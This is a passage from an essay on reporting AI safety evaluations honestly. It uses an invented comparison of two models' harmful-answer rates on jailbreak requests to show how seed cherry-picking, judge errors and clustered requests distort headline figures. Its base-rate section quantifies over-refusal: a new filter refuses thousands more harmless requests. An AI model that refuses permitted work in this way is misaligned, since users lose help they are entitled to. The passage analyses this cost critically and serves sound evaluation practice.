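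The line for seeds then shows that the developer ran the new model five times and published the best run. Its runs produced 4, 8, 7, 9 and 7 harmful answers, 35 in all. The older model's runs produced 10, 9, 11, 8 and 12, or 50 in all. Over all the runs, the new model produced 30% fewer harmful answers.

People next check the judge by reading the 85 answers it flagged as harmful. They agree that 20 of the older model's 50 flagged answers were harmful, compared with 25 of the newer model's 35. Perhaps the older model explained its refusals at length and the judge misclassified the explanations as harmful help.

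| Stage | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | 5% (20 of 400 requests) | 1% (4 of 400) | 80% fall |
| One answer per request for both | 2.5% (10 of 400) | 1% (4 of 400) | 60% fall |
| All five runs of both | 2.5% (50 of 2,000 answers) | 1.75% (35 of 2,000) | 30% fall |
| After people check the flagged answers | 1% (20 of 2,000) | 1.25% (25 of 2,000) | 25% rise |

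The last row shows how much the comparison depends on the judge's errors for each system. If the judge had been wrong about 20 of each model's flagged answers, 30 and 15 harmful answers would have remained, a fall of 50%. The row doesn't show that the newer model is more dangerous, since a difference of five answers could easily be chance. It also leaves out harmful answers the judge missed, which people could estimate by reading a sample of the unflagged ones.

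Even the 30% fall is uncertain. In the item-level results, the older model gave more flagged answers on 13 requests (two more on eight of them and one more on five), and the newer model gave more on four (two more on two and one more on two). The paired difference is 0.75 percentage points with a standard error of 0.34, which would be just significant if the requests were independent. But the requests come from 40 jailbreak templates with ten requests each. If the differences within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows to 0.47 and the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 1.7 points.

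The line for base rate and threshold shows that the new model's added filter has raised the share of real users' harmless requests that the system refuses from 1% to 6%. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the announced rates are right. In 100,000 requests, the new system would give four fewer harmful answers than the old one and refuse 4,995 more harmless requests.

The developer could still accurately report that people confirmed 20 harmful answers from the older model and 25 from the newer one, out of 2,000 each, and that the test can't establish which model is safer. That result would be unimpressive, but the only extra work would be reading 85 answers and counting refusals on ordinary traffic.

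### Cost and secrecy

Small evaluators may not have the money to do all this. The Network treats cost as a constraint and leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. The minimum report suggests an order. Evaluators can first state the formula, the number of attempts and how the developer picked a seed, which takes almost no effort, and add an interval with a few lines of code. They can then read the flagged answers, which are few when failures are rare. Repeated training runs are expensive, but the report only has to state how many there were. A single run is acceptable if the evaluator limits the claim to that model.

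Documentation also takes staff time and can delay a release. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge both drawbacks, but point out that good records can save work later because staff can find information more easily. A developer that has to compare its next model with the current one will want the item-level results anyway.

Publishing harmful requests is a more serious worry because a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. Developers might also train future models on the list, which would spoil the test. Amironesei and Dunietz accept that evaluation results that help users judge a model can also help malicious people. The Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to prevent contamination.

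However, most of the minimum report doesn't need the text. A row could read "request 217, template 12, weapons, older model 2 of 5, newer model 0 of 5". With 400 such rows, readers could compare the two models request by request, account for related requests, and apply any scoring rule that uses up to five attempts. If even the category would help an attacker, the developer could replace it with a code.

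Readers still couldn't check whether a request was harmful or whether the judge was right. Chouldechova and colleagues had to read the political requests in one jailbreak test to find that most weren't clearly harmful. Outsiders can only do this if they can see the text. An independent body can also hold the test items itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary programme in which NIST scores submitted models on blind test data. NIST warned against reading too much into the early results, because the first version has few data sets and tasks. The same arrangement could work for harmful requests if the body published its counting rules and error rates.

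### Compliance without substance

A developer can also complete every item on a checklist and still mislead readers. Zeng and colleagues found invalid tests just as often in journals with stricter policies as in others, so requiring statistics doesn't ensure that they are correct. A checklist may even create misplaced trust if nobody checks its contents, because, as Amironesei and Dunietz observe, superficial documentation might still bring more trust than none.

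Asking for numbers instead of a "yes" reduces this risk. A researcher who used an invalid test can still answer "yes" to a question about error bars, but someone is more likely to notice if 400 rows of published results contradict the headline. Amironesei and Dunietz use a similar principle in their draft, where "shall" marks a condition for claiming conformity and creates no legal duty. A developer may claim to conform only if its document meets every requirement, so outsiders can disprove a false claim.

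Neither approach deals with a developer who runs 20 seeds and reports five. The Network advises evaluators to keep full logs and to label each run as debugging, development or final testing. An auditor with access to those logs could count the final runs. Without an auditor, readers have to trust the developer's count, even under a voluntary standard.

### Average and worst-case figures

Some critics would object that the minimum report still concentrates on averages. For a serious harm, the one request that reliably gets a dangerous answer may matter most, and a fall in the average is little evidence that this request has stopped working. The guidance partly supports this view. The Network recommends worst-case statistics for assessing risk, and the Princeton researchers argue that rare catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than frequent harmless ones. In the invented example, two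 requests drew flagged answers only from the newer model. If people confirmed that those answers were harmful and both requests were about weapons, they would matter more than a fall in harmful answers about copyright.

Developers should therefore publish worst-case figures as well, such as the success rate after many attempts, the worst category and the worst training run. But these figures depend even more than averages do on how the testers looked for failures, and they can also change by chance. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 2.5% in each of ten categories, and the test has 40 requests per category. There is a 56% chance that at least one category will show a failure rate of 7.5% or higher. A developer who compared the worst category before and after a change could easily find a large improvement that was due only to chance.

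The worst result also tends to get worse as testers run more trials, just as the best result gets better. If two methods were equally safe, a developer who tested two training runs would usually report a better worst case than one who tested ten. A worst-case figure therefore needs the number of attempts, seeds and categories beside it. A comparison between two systems is fair only if the testers searched equally hard for failures in both.
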